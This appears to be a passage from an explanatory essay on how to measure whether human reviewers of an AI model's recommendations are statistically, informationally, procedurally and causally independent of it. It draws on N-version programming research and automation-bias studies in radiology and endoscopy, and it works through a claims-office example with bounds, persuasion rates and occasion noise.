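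Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, apply this formula to a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. They note that having the two read separately ensures only that, on any given mammogram, the program's output doesn't affect the radiologist's chance of spotting the cancer. If the same cancers are hard for both to spot, the radiologist and the program will still tend to miss them together.

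Average miss rates can therefore be a poor guide to which reviewer to hire. A second reviewer who missed 60% of errors on easy claims and 50% on hard ones would be worse on average (55% against 50%), but would let through only 51 of the model's 100 errors, compared with the first reviewer's 74. If the first reviewer instead missed 80% on easy claims and 20% on hard ones, only 26 would get through. The covariance would then be negative, and the model and reviewer together would do better than chance predicts.

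The same reasoning applies to improving the model. Strigini and colleagues give an invented example with realistic magnitudes, in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. Making the program ten times less likely to miss the easy ones lowers the radiologist's overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%, because the radiologist does much worse on difficult cancers when the program misses them.

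Shared difficulty can also look like influence. In the claims example, the reviewer never sees the model's answers, yet goes wrong on 74% of the claims where the model is wrong and on 47% of those where it is right. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the model's errors had misled the reviewer. Strigini and colleagues warn that this problem can arise even within a class of cases that looks uniform, because some of the cases may be harder than others. Separating the two explanations takes other data, such as those reanalysed in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013), where 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support.

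### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, turns the formula into a single measure for AI systems that write and check software, called the coincident-failure ratio. It is the actual escape rate divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. In the claims example it is 7.4%/5%, or 1.48. A ratio of 1 indicates statistical independence. A higher ratio means the pair tends to fail on the same cases, and a lower ratio means one tends to succeed where the other fails.

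The model's error rate appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the model's own errors ÷ miss rate on errors planted separately

Here that is 74%/50%. An office can estimate the second rate by planting errors in cases, as long as whoever plants them doesn't take them from the model.

The reviewer misses 50% of planted errors only if they are spread over easy and hard claims in the same proportions as ordinary work. A tester who wanted realistic errors might put 90% of them in hard claims, because that is where the model fails. The reviewer would then miss 74% of the planted errors too, and the ratio would be a reassuring 1.00. If the tester planted errors only in easy claims, the ratio would be 3.7. The realistic set is better for estimating how many errors get through, but it can't show that the same claims are hard for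 both the reviewer and the model.

The model's errors are also hard to find. If the office learns about them mainly when reviewers object, it will count the errors reviewers caught and overlook many they missed, which makes the ratio too low. Someone has to establish T for a sample of claims chosen without regard to what the reviewer decided.

The ratio is also imprecise in small samples. If a reviewer misses 74 of 100 errors of one kind and 50 of 100 of the other, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 1.9. If the reviewer misses 15 of 20 and 10 of 20, it runs from 0.9 to 2.5, so the office could not rule out independence. The office also should not rank reviewers by the ratio, because someone who misses half the planted errors can't have a ratio above 2, and someone who misses 80% can't have one above 1.25. A very poor reviewer will therefore look fairly independent. It is better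 to report both miss rates alongside the ratio.

Ghanem stresses that independence is a property of a particular reviewer paired with a particular model. A reviewer who shares few blind spots with one model may share many with its replacement, so he recommends measuring independence again after every update and separately for each type of error. He also predicts that the ratio will be higher when reviewers see the model's verdict before recording their own judgment. The prediction is plausible, but his paper contains no new experiment and cites only indirect support for it.

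### Programs that failed together

The idea comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, in the hope that different teams' mistakes won't coincide.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope is too optimistic. They defined *θ(x)* as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability *θ(x)*², so over all inputs the chance of a joint failure is

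E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

This is the covariance formula for two programs from the same population, whose covariance is the variance of *θ*. A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Otherwise, programs written in isolation will fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that when one program fails, the input was probably difficult, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

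The effect can be very large when failures are rare. In a small invented example from their review, a random program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying that rate by itself gives about 0.003% as the share of inputs on which two programs both fail, but the true share is 0.37%, or 110 times as high.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on real programs. Students at two American universities, told not to discuss the project with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and then ran on a million more. The researchers compared its output with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

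Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, since they turned up at both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The researchers found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these mistakes. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers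 were "surprisingly similar".

Most of the programmers were students with little professional experience, and they all wrote the same short program, so the factor of ten has no general significance. Knight and Leveson restricted their conclusion to this application. The broader finding, that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, has held up better. Ghanem describes a 2026 replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus with 48 versions written by AI coding agents. Their failures also overlapped substantially, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

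A second opinion can still be useful despite these results. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson grouped their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. In the 2026 replication, majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

A human reviewer and a model may also share fewer mistakes than two programmers do. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. Ghanem expects people to share fewer blind spots with a model than another model would, because people learn differently and from different material. The eyelid textbook is a reason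 not to assume this, and he agrees that each pairing of reviewer and model needs measuring.

### Testing whether a reviewer adds information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for informational independence and applied it to emergency doctors. Their data cover 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days or, if sent home, return within 30 days.

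The null hypothesis is that, among patients with the same nine facts, the doctor's decision is unrelated to the outcome. The test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who are identical, or nearly so, on the nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions. The outcomes stay where they are.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, here 1,000, and compare the counts with the number of wrong decisions in the real data.

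If doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swapping decisions between two patients with the same nine facts makes no difference, and the real data should look like any of the shuffled versions. If almost every shuffle produces more errors than the doctors made, we can reject the null hypothesis.

A swap changes nothing in most pairs, because the two patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, only 44 could affect the count. In 42 of them, the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other one home. If they had been guessing, the chance of getting at least 42 of the 44 right would be about one in 18 billion.

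Rejection means that the doctors' decisions contain information about outcomes that no algorithm could extract from those nine facts. That information might include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out but a doctor can ask about. Doctors can have such information and still be less accurate than the formula. Their decisions were right for 55% of patients, because they admitted 86% when only about 42% needed it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%. A cut-off of 7 would have been right for 79%, but would have missed more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission.

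The test shows that the doctors add something, but it doesn't measure how much. Failing to reject the null hypothesis would also be only weak evidence that they add nothing. When the researchers used only 100 pairs from the same data, the p-value was 0.061, and a hasty reader might have concluded that the doctors added nothing.

More seriously, admission can affect the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed may get an urgent procedure partly because a specialist is on hand, and the doctor who admitted them would then appear to have foreseen the need for it. To reduce this risk, the researchers count returns to hospital and point out that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure. They acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with decisions that change outcomes. The problem is greater in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is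 to change how students do. If the advisers' actions are related to later results, they may have known which students to help, or the help may have worked. The paper treats rejection of the null hypothesis as a necessary condition for expert targeting.

A claims office can use the same approach, but when the model reads entire files, few pairs of claims have identical inputs. Alur and colleagues allow matching on the model's output instead, for instance by pairing claims with the same recommendation and similar stated probabilities. Rejecting the null hypothesis then shows that the reviewer adds information that this model's output lacks, though a better model might find the same information in the file.

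The test does not require D(0). The model is wrong on 10% of claims, so if X's or Y's 50 overrides were unrelated to the truth, about 5 of them would have corrected an error. For each reviewer, 40 did. Both reviewers therefore add information to the model's recommendations, even though Y gave way to the model on 200 claims. V accepted every recommendation and can't pass the test, because swapping identical decisions never changes the count.

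### Must a good reviewer be independent?

A good reviewer seems to need independence from the model, because the office employs reviewers to catch the model's errors, and people who rely on the model will repeat them.

But an independent reviewer can still be useless. Suppose 80% of claims are valid, and a reviewer accepts every claim without opening the file or looking at the model's recommendation. This reviewer is right 80% of the time and is procedurally and causally independent. If the model is equally accurate on valid and invalid claims, the reviewer is also statistically independent of it. For example, in a batch of 1,000 claims, a model with a 10% error rate on both kinds wrongly accepts 20 of the 200 invalid claims. The reviewer and the model then share 20 mistakes, exactly as chance predicts. The reviewer's answers are still worthless because they are known in advance.

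An independent reviewer can add information and still make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose a reviewer is wrong on 30% of claims, whichever answer is correct, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. They will disagree with the model on 340 of 1,000 claims, and the model will be right on 270 of those. If the reviewer's answer is final, the office gets 700 right answers instead of the model's 900. The disagreements are still informative, because the model is wrong on 21% of them and on less than 5% of the other claims. The office should send those 340 claims to a more skilled colleague instead of letting this reviewer decide them.

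Dependence, for its part, is often sensible. Forbidding Y to be influenced by the model would have cost the office 160 right answers.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about how much weight a layperson should give to agreement among experts. Alvin Goldman argued that an opinion that depends entirely on someone else's adds no weight to it. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Zach Barnett proposes asking instead whether one should have expected the experts to agree. If anyone could have been sure beforehand that they would, their agreement should count for no more than a single expert's opinion.

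Barnett's criterion suits review tasks well because it can give weight to a reviewer who has seen the recommendation, provided that the reviewer might have objected. Y accepted 950 recommendations, of which 93.7% were right, compared with 90% of all the model's recommendations, so Y's acceptance was some evidence that a recommendation was right. That evidence came entirely from the 750 claims on which Y had agreed with the model from the start, where the model was right 94.7% of the time. On the 200 claims where Y first disagreed and then accepted the recommendation, the model was right 90% of the time, the same as its overall rate. Someone who knew that Y had changed its answer on a claim therefore had no reason to become more confident in the recommendation because Y accepted it.

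The argument for independence is sound if independence means that a reviewer must be able to give the office information that isn't in the model's output, but not if it means that the model's output must never change the reviewer's mind.

### Choosing the sense that fits the purpose

An office that wants to know how many errors will get past its reviewers should look at statistical independence, above all how often reviewers miss the model's errors. Organisational separation is a weak substitute. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

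Informational independence is the relevant sense when deciding whether to keep human reviewers. If reviewers add no information to what the model already provides, they can't improve its accuracy, although there may be other reasons to have a person decide. If they do add information, the office still has to work out how to use it, as the reviewer with 340 disagreements shows.

Procedural independence matters when the office uses reviewers' answers to check or retrain the model. Reviewers who have seen the recommendation may copy its errors into the data meant to reveal them. Answering before seeing the recommendation prevents this copying, but it doesn't prevent errors that the reviewer and the model both learned from the same source. Methods that score reviewers by comparing them with each other have the same weakness, since they usually assume conditional independence, meaning that the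 reviewers' answers have no remaining association once T is known.

Procedural independence is also the easiest of the four to enforce, because software can hide the recommendation until the reviewer has answered. A time stamp showing that the reviewer answered first does not prove the other three, because a reviewer can record an honest answer and then abandon it a minute after seeing the recommendation.

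The legal question in SCHUFA concerns causal independence, since the court looked at whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one. Causal independence also matters to an office about to change its model, because X would keep making the same decisions and Y might not. Neither the coincident-failure ratio nor the test by Alur and colleagues can determine whether a reviewer is causally independent, because both give the same result for X and Y when applied to final decisions.

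## The decision the reviewer would have made without the model

A recommendation changed a reviewer's decision if D(1), the decision made with the recommendation, differs from D(0), the decision made without it. Only one of the two can be observed, because a reviewer deciding a particular claim at a particular moment either sees the recommendation or doesn't. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) deals with the same problem in media research, where nobody can observe how a Fox News viewer would have voted in the same election without watching the channel.

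Any substitute for the decision the reviewer would have made without the model has to come from a different reviewer, a different case or a different time. A colleague has different habits, another case has different facts, and the same reviewer may judge the same case differently a month later.

Some studies don't account for what the reviewer would have decided without the model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which tested residents in breast imaging, counts an answer as automation bias whenever it matches a wrong AI suggestion, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone.

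### Four kinds of case

Consider only the claims that the model recommends rejecting. Each belongs to one of four kinds:

| Kind of case | Decision without the recommendation, D(0) | Decision with it, D(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected regardless | Reject | Reject |
| Accepted regardless | Accept | Accept |
| Persuaded | Accept | Reject |
| Pushed away | Reject | Accept |

A reviewer who would have rejected a claim without the model may approve it after the model recommends rejection. Suppose the reviewer would have rejected the claim because the treatment looked unnecessary, but the model recommends rejection because the policy had expired. The reviewer checks, finds that the customer had renewed the policy, and approves the claim, giving the claimant the benefit of the doubt on everything else.

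The office's files don't show which of these kinds a case is. When a reviewer rejected a claim after seeing the recommendation, the recommendation may have persuaded them, or they might have rejected the claim anyway.

### Withholding the recommendation at random

Suppose the office hides the recommendation on a random half of these claims. Reviewers reject 70% of the claims when they see the recommendation and 50% when they don't. Random selection gives both halves roughly the same mix of the four kinds, so

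- rejected regardless + persuaded = 70%
- rejected regardless + pushed away = 50%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives persuaded − pushed away = 20%, which is the average effect of showing the recommendation. The experiment identifies this effect without further assumptions, but it doesn't identify the share of persuaded cases.

That share can't be below 20%, because the share pushed away can't be negative. It can't be above 50% either, because the recommendation can only persuade a reviewer to reject a claim they would otherwise have accepted, and reviewers accept 50% of the claims without it. Everything in between fits the data:

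| | Rejected regardless | Accepted regardless | Persuaded | Pushed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest persuaded cases | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| An intermediate mix | 35% | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| Most persuaded cases | 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% |

In general, if reviewers reject a share *s* of the claims with the recommendation shown and a share *h* with it hidden, the bounds are

max(0, s − h) ≤ persuaded ≤ min(s, 1 − h).

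These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) notes that nobody can tighten them without additional assumptions. Increasing the sample from 400 claims in each half to 40,000 reduces the margin of error on the 20-point effect from about 6.6 points to less than one, but the share of persuaded cases could still be anything from 20% to 50%. In the Dane County bail trial, the same calculation gives a range of 8% to 52% for hearings in which the formula recommended cash bail.

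Sorting the claims into groups can narrow the range for persuaded cases. Suppose half the claims are simple and half are complicated. Reviewers reject 90% of the simple claims with the recommendation and 80% without it. For the complicated claims, the rates are 50% and 20%. The overall rates are still 70% and 50%, but persuaded cases must make up between 10% and 20% of the simple claims and between 30% and 50% of the complicated ones, or between 20% and 35% overall. The office has to choose the groups using facts it knew before the reviewer decided.

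The office can also use this design to tell X and Y apart, which no statistic based on their final decisions could do. If it hides the recommendation on 100 random claims out of 1,000, X will still agree with the model on about 95 of them and Y on about 75. Because Y seldom disagrees with the model when the recommendation is shown, Y's persuaded cases have narrow bounds of 20% to 25% of all claims.

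Y is right on 77% of claims without the model and 93% with it, so withholding the model's recommendation on 100 claims would lead to about 16 extra mistakes affecting real claimants. But as Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, the design is feasible even where the law requires a human decision, because a person decides every case in both groups.

When the model's recommendation is hidden, a reviewer who has worked with the model for a year may still guess what it would have been. Their decisions on these cases show how they decide without seeing the recommendation, which may differ from how they would decide if they had never used the model.

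### Assuming that nobody is pushed away

If no recommendation pushes a reviewer toward the opposite decision, the share of persuaded cases in the example is exactly 20%. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. Jun and Lee use it to calculate the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who take an action after receiving a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. Here that is 20/50, or 40%. For claims that the model recommends rejecting, the persuasion rate equals the reliance level. Without the assumption, the reliance level could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

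*Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* considers monotonicity plausible for persuasive messages. The assumption is less safe in review tasks, because a reviewer can check a recommendation and may find a mistake that discredits the rest of it. Reviewers who dislike the model may also react against its recommendations, and reviewers with an override target have to reject some recommendations to meet it.

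There is some evidence that reviewers can move away from a model's advice. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious regions. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, which looks like persuasion. But on the 14 cancer-free cases that the tool wrongly marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly flagged without AI. Only two flagged it when the tool had placed three marks on the images.

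Perhaps the readers took unmarked regions to be clear and then dismissed the marks that were there. Or they may simply have become less willing to report anything by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the tool displayed. No group read the mammograms twice without AI, so this second explanation can't be ruled out. The 32-point fall in sensitivity is therefore weaker evidence that the tool persuaded the readers than it first appears.

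An office can assume a limit on how often the model pushes reviewers away, rather than assuming that it never does or making no assumption. In the example, each percentage point of claims on which reviewers are pushed away adds a point to the persuaded share. If the office is confident that this happens on at most 5% of claims, the persuaded share is between 20% and 25%.

### Showing different advice on the same case

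A second design randomly varies the recommendation, so that some reviewers see "reject" on a claim and others see "accept" on the same claim. If they then decide differently, the difficulty of the claim can't be the reason.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran such an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed the same eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was right for six of them and wrong for two, chosen at random for each doctor. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but human experts had written all of it.

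Radiologists' accuracy was 40.1 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other doctors' was 37.5 points lower. Whether the advice was attributed to AI made no detectable difference to accuracy in either group, so the experiment measures susceptibility to advice in general rather than to AI advice.

The results also include how many radiologists rejected both, one or neither of the wrong diagnoses, which implies that they accepted about half of them. With right advice, they must have been wrong about 10% of the time. The bounds from the claims example then place the share of readings in which the advice decided whether the radiologist was scored as right between 40% and 50%. The range is narrow because radiologists with right advice were seldom wrong. (The scoring was generous, since a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis counted as right whatever they proposed instead.)

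However, nobody read the X-rays without advice, so D(0) is still missing. If radiologists alone would have been right 80% of the time, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points and right advice raised it by 10. If they would have been right 60% of the time, wrong advice lowered it by 10 points and right advice raised it by 30. A third group working without advice would provide the missing figure, and an office planning such a test should include one.

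Gaube and colleagues also label the 27.5% of radiologists who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and the 28.3% who rejected both "critical". But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, we would expect about 25% in each group. The data are weak evidence that some radiologists are more easily misled than others, and two cases per person are far too few to identify which ones.

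The better-known experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, is harder to interpret. Besides the drops for the least and most experienced readers, it found that moderately experienced readers were right on 81.3% of mammograms with a right suggestion and 24.8% with a wrong one. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the other 28, unless the wrong suggestions were assigned at random. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledge having no comparison with unaided reading. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 56 points, but it could explain some of it.

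### Is it acceptable to show false advice?

To vary the recommendation, experimenters usually deliberately show some reviewers wrong advice, often without telling them. In a simulation study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). They would probably have made some of these mistakes anyway, since they were wrong on about 14% of unaltered cases when reading unaided.

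Deceiving a reviewer about an old, anonymous case is fairly easy to defend, because no patient depends on the answer. Gaube and colleagues used X-rays from a public research database. The doctors in the study consented to take part and could leave at any time, but they did not know when they consented that some of the advice was false. The university's review board exempted the study from full ethical review.

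False advice on a live claim is much harder to justify. The radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis in about half their readings, so an office that tried this on live claims should expect to harm some claimants. It could instead run the test on closed claims and tell reviewers when they start the job that occasional tests will include wrong recommendations. The warning may make them more suspicious than usual, but they would have agreed to the deception and would have less reason to distrust every later recommendation when they learn of a particular test.

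A study can use two real models instead of inventing errors. At Seoul National University Hospital, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases alone and then with help from one of two language models, assigned at random. According to RT Medical, one model was right on 76% of cases and the other on 27%. Where the two models disagree, readers see different advice on the same case. Better-written rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but raised the odds of accepting wrong ones by 71%. An office could run the same comparison with its current model and a proposed replacement. If both are good enough to use, it could do so on live claims, though it would learn nothing about claims on which the models agree.

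### Reviewers who disagree with themselves

So far we have treated D(0) as fixed, though unobserved. But experts who judge the same case twice often give different answers. This variation is called occasion noise.

*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) analysed two sets of repeated diagnoses. In the first, 102 radiologists read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed 21% of their diagnoses, and the middle half of the group changed between 14% and 28%. In the second, 13 physicians judged 300 images of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and changed about 13% of their diagnoses.

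Suppose a claims reviewer repeats their own unaided decision 85% of the time. If they reject a given claim with probability *P* on each occasion, the chance that two decisions on it differ is

P(1 − P) + (1 − P)P = 2P(1 − P).

Setting this equal to 15% gives a *P* of about 0.92 or 0.08, so the reviewer would make their usual decision on any claim 92% of the time. But this assumes that all claims are equally clear. A reviewer who was perfectly consistent on 70% of claims and effectively tossed a coin on the other 30% would also repeat 85% of their decisions.

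Real reviewers are probably closer to the second description. Litvinova and colleagues found that how often experts reversed themselves varied far more from case to case than from expert to expert. Reversals were most common on cases that had divided the experts the first time. The decision a reviewer would have made without the model may therefore be nearly certain for an ordinary claim, but little more predictable than a coin toss for a claim on which the office's reviewers disagree.

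Random variation in a reviewer's decisions can look like the model's influence. Suppose this reviewer decides 1,000 claims without the model and disagrees with it on 250. Three months later, they decide the same claims with the model's recommendations on the screen, but ignore them. About 150 decisions will change anyway. Since the reviewer agrees with the model about as often as before, roughly 75 of those changes will be towards the recommendation and 75 away from it. An analyst who counts only the changes towards it will wrongly report that the model persuaded the reviewer in 75 cases, a reliance level of 75/250, or 30%.

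Subtracting the changes in the other direction gives the right average effect, zero. Comparing randomly chosen halves does this automatically, because noise affects both halves equally. But the assumption that nobody is pushed away still fails if D(0) means what the reviewer would have decided on another day, because noise alone will then produce some cases that look pushed away.

This check can be applied to a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can develop into cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged videos with and without AI. The two diagnoses differed in 122 of 1,034 pairs. With AI, the diagnosis moved towards the AI's answer in 106 of these and away from it in 16. Noise alone would have split them about evenly, so the AI clearly had an influence. Its net effect was 90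 diagnoses, or 8.7% of all pairs.

The researchers attribute 11 of the 16 movements away, in which doctors gave up a right answer that the AI shared, to algorithm aversion. Noise is at least as good an explanation. The doctors had agreed with the AI on 724 diagnoses before seeing its answer, and they reversed only 16 of them (2.2%). Radiologists and spine specialists reverse themselves much more often with no AI involved.

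An unchanged total can hide changes in individual judgments. In the brain scan study by Kim and colleagues, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the software had marked a false finding. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 in both conditions. This means there was no net effect, but the 19 readings may not have been the same ones each time. To estimate how many individual changes to expect from noise, a study needs some readers to judge the cases twice without AI.

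### Can anyone call a single decision independent?

Because of occasion noise, a reviewer might decide the same claim differently next month. For a single claim, it therefore makes sense to ask whether the recommendation changed the chance of rejection. If the reviewer would reject the claim 92% of the time with or without the recommendation, the recommendation has no influence on that claim on average. One decision isn't enough to determine that chance.

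Group data still support a rough answer. Suppose a claimant is among the 70% whom reviewers rejected after seeing the recommendation, and asks whether they would have been accepted without it. Persuaded cases make up 20% to 50% of all claims in this group, so they make up 29% to 71% of the rejections (20/70 to 50/70). Because that range includes 50%, a court that asks whether something is more likely than not could not decide either way.

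If reviewers reject claims more than twice as often with the model's recommendation as without it, the recommendation must have changed the decision in more than half of the rejections made with it. With rejection rates of 70% and 30%, for instance, the minimum share is 40/70, or 57%. This holds even if the recommendation leads some reviewers to accept claims they would otherwise have rejected. But it depends on which claims the court treats as comparable, and the claimant's own file may have been unusually clear.

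For one disputed file, a court could ask the office to give it to several other reviewers who haven't seen the recommendation. If 19 out of 20 reject the claim, the original reviewer would probably have rejected it too. The Wilson interval for their rejection rate runs from 76% to 99%. If the 20 split evenly, the original decision may have depended on the recommendation, but it may also have depended on the day the reviewer opened the file. The exercise shows what the reviewer's colleagues would do, so it is weaker evidence about a reviewer known to be unusually strict or lenient.

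An auditor is better placed than a court because they don't have to reach a verdict on any single claim. They can reasonably ask for decision rates on randomly chosen claims with the recommendation shown and withheld, the resulting range for persuaded cases, and how often reviewers repeated their decision when they judged a case twice without the model. They can also ask whether reviewers wrote down a view before seeing the recommendation, which the mammography researchers who altered the AI's ratings suggest clinics do.

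In Y's case, these data would show that the model changed at least about 200 of 1,000 decisions. But each claimant could show only a 21% to 26% chance that their decision was among those changed, because Y followed the recommendation on 950 claims. If the law forbids decisions that rest decisively on the model, requiring each claimant to prove their own case would leave nearly all of the affected claimants without a remedy. Ordering the office to have the claims decided again by people who can't see the recommendation would cover all of them.

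## Asking the reviewer first, or estimating the missing answer

Withholding the recommendation on random claims shows how often it changes decisions overall, but not which decisions it changes. To study individual claims, an office needs D(0) as well as D(1) for each one. It can ask reviewers for an answer before they see the recommendation. Medical imaging researchers often have the same person read the same scans twice, weeks apart, with help only one time. If nobody recorded an unaided answer, a statistical model can estimate what it would probably have been.

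### Recording an answer before the recommendation appears

Most of the reliance measures described earlier use the reviewer's first answer as D(0). *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a typical procedure, in which the accountant records a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the software displays any AI output.

This first answer equals D(0) only if the reviewer works as carefully as they would if no recommendation were coming. People may put less effort into an answer they can still change, especially if they expect the model to correct their mistakes. They may also put in more effort than usual because they know someone will compare the two answers.

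Careless first answers can badly distort the results. Suppose X, who never changes a decision because of the model, skims the files the first time. On 100 claims, X's first answer differs from the recommendation, although X would have agreed with it after a careful reading. X then sees the recommendation, reads the file properly and settles on the answer X would have reached alone. The records contain 150 initial disagreements instead of 50, and X ended up with the model's answer on 100 of them, so X's reliance level appears to be 0.67 when it is really 0.

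*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) contains the best direct test of this. 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once without AI and once with a deliberately fallible AI, 28 days apart. In the AI session, they gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Judged by the image library's labels, 60.4% of these first answers were right, the same share as in the session without AI, so knowing that help was coming did not noticeably lower the students' accuracy.

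However, only the AI session required students to tick the features they could see before diagnosing. If the checklist made them more careful, it could have hidden a loss of effort. The students also did not always try hard without AI, since they answered in under three seconds in 19% of those trials, though many of these images were easy. The experiment had 51 people, so it could have missed a fall of two or three points.

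An office can run a cleaner test by telling reviewers beforehand, for a random set of claims, that no recommendation will follow, and then comparing their answers with first answers on the other claims. It needs about 1,100 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. If it can't learn the correct answers, it can still compare how often each set of answers matches the model's recommendations.

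A reviewer who gives a careful first answer may still have learned from the model, or lost skills by using it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define this "skilling effect" as the difference in outcomes between people who have just lost access to an algorithm after using it on every earlier case and people who never had it. The effect is negative if using the algorithm made people's unaided decisions worse. To estimate it, they propose a trial in which some people always have the algorithm, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with how behaviour changes under repeated exposure.

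Which version of D(0) an office needs depends on the question it is trying to answer. If a claimant asks whether the recommendation changed a decision, the office needs to know what this reviewer, after a year of using the model, would have decided without it that day, and first answers are suitable for that. If a manager asks whether the office should have bought the model, the office needs to know how reviewers would decide if they had never used it, and first answers recorded after a year of use may be misleading.

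### Reluctance to change a recorded answer

Asking first can also change D(1), because people who have committed to an answer may be unwilling to abandon it. If so, the office learns D(0) but no longer observes the final decision the reviewer would have made in ordinary work, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output immediately. The other eight recorded their diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them.

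The eight who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. In 65 of those revisions, they switched to the AI's answer, so they adopted it for about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with it. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the group that saw its output immediately.

The difference is only two percentage points partly because most findings were obviously absent, which left no room for influence. The published figures imply that the answer-first group initially disagreed with the AI on about 11.6% of findings. If the other group would have disagreed equally often without AI, seeing its output immediately reduced their disagreement rate from 11.6% to 9%. They therefore went along with the AI on about 22% of the findings where they would otherwise have disagreed. This estimate is rough, because each agreement rate has a standard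 error of about one percentage point, but it suggests that reliance measured by asking first could be far lower than reliance in ordinary work.

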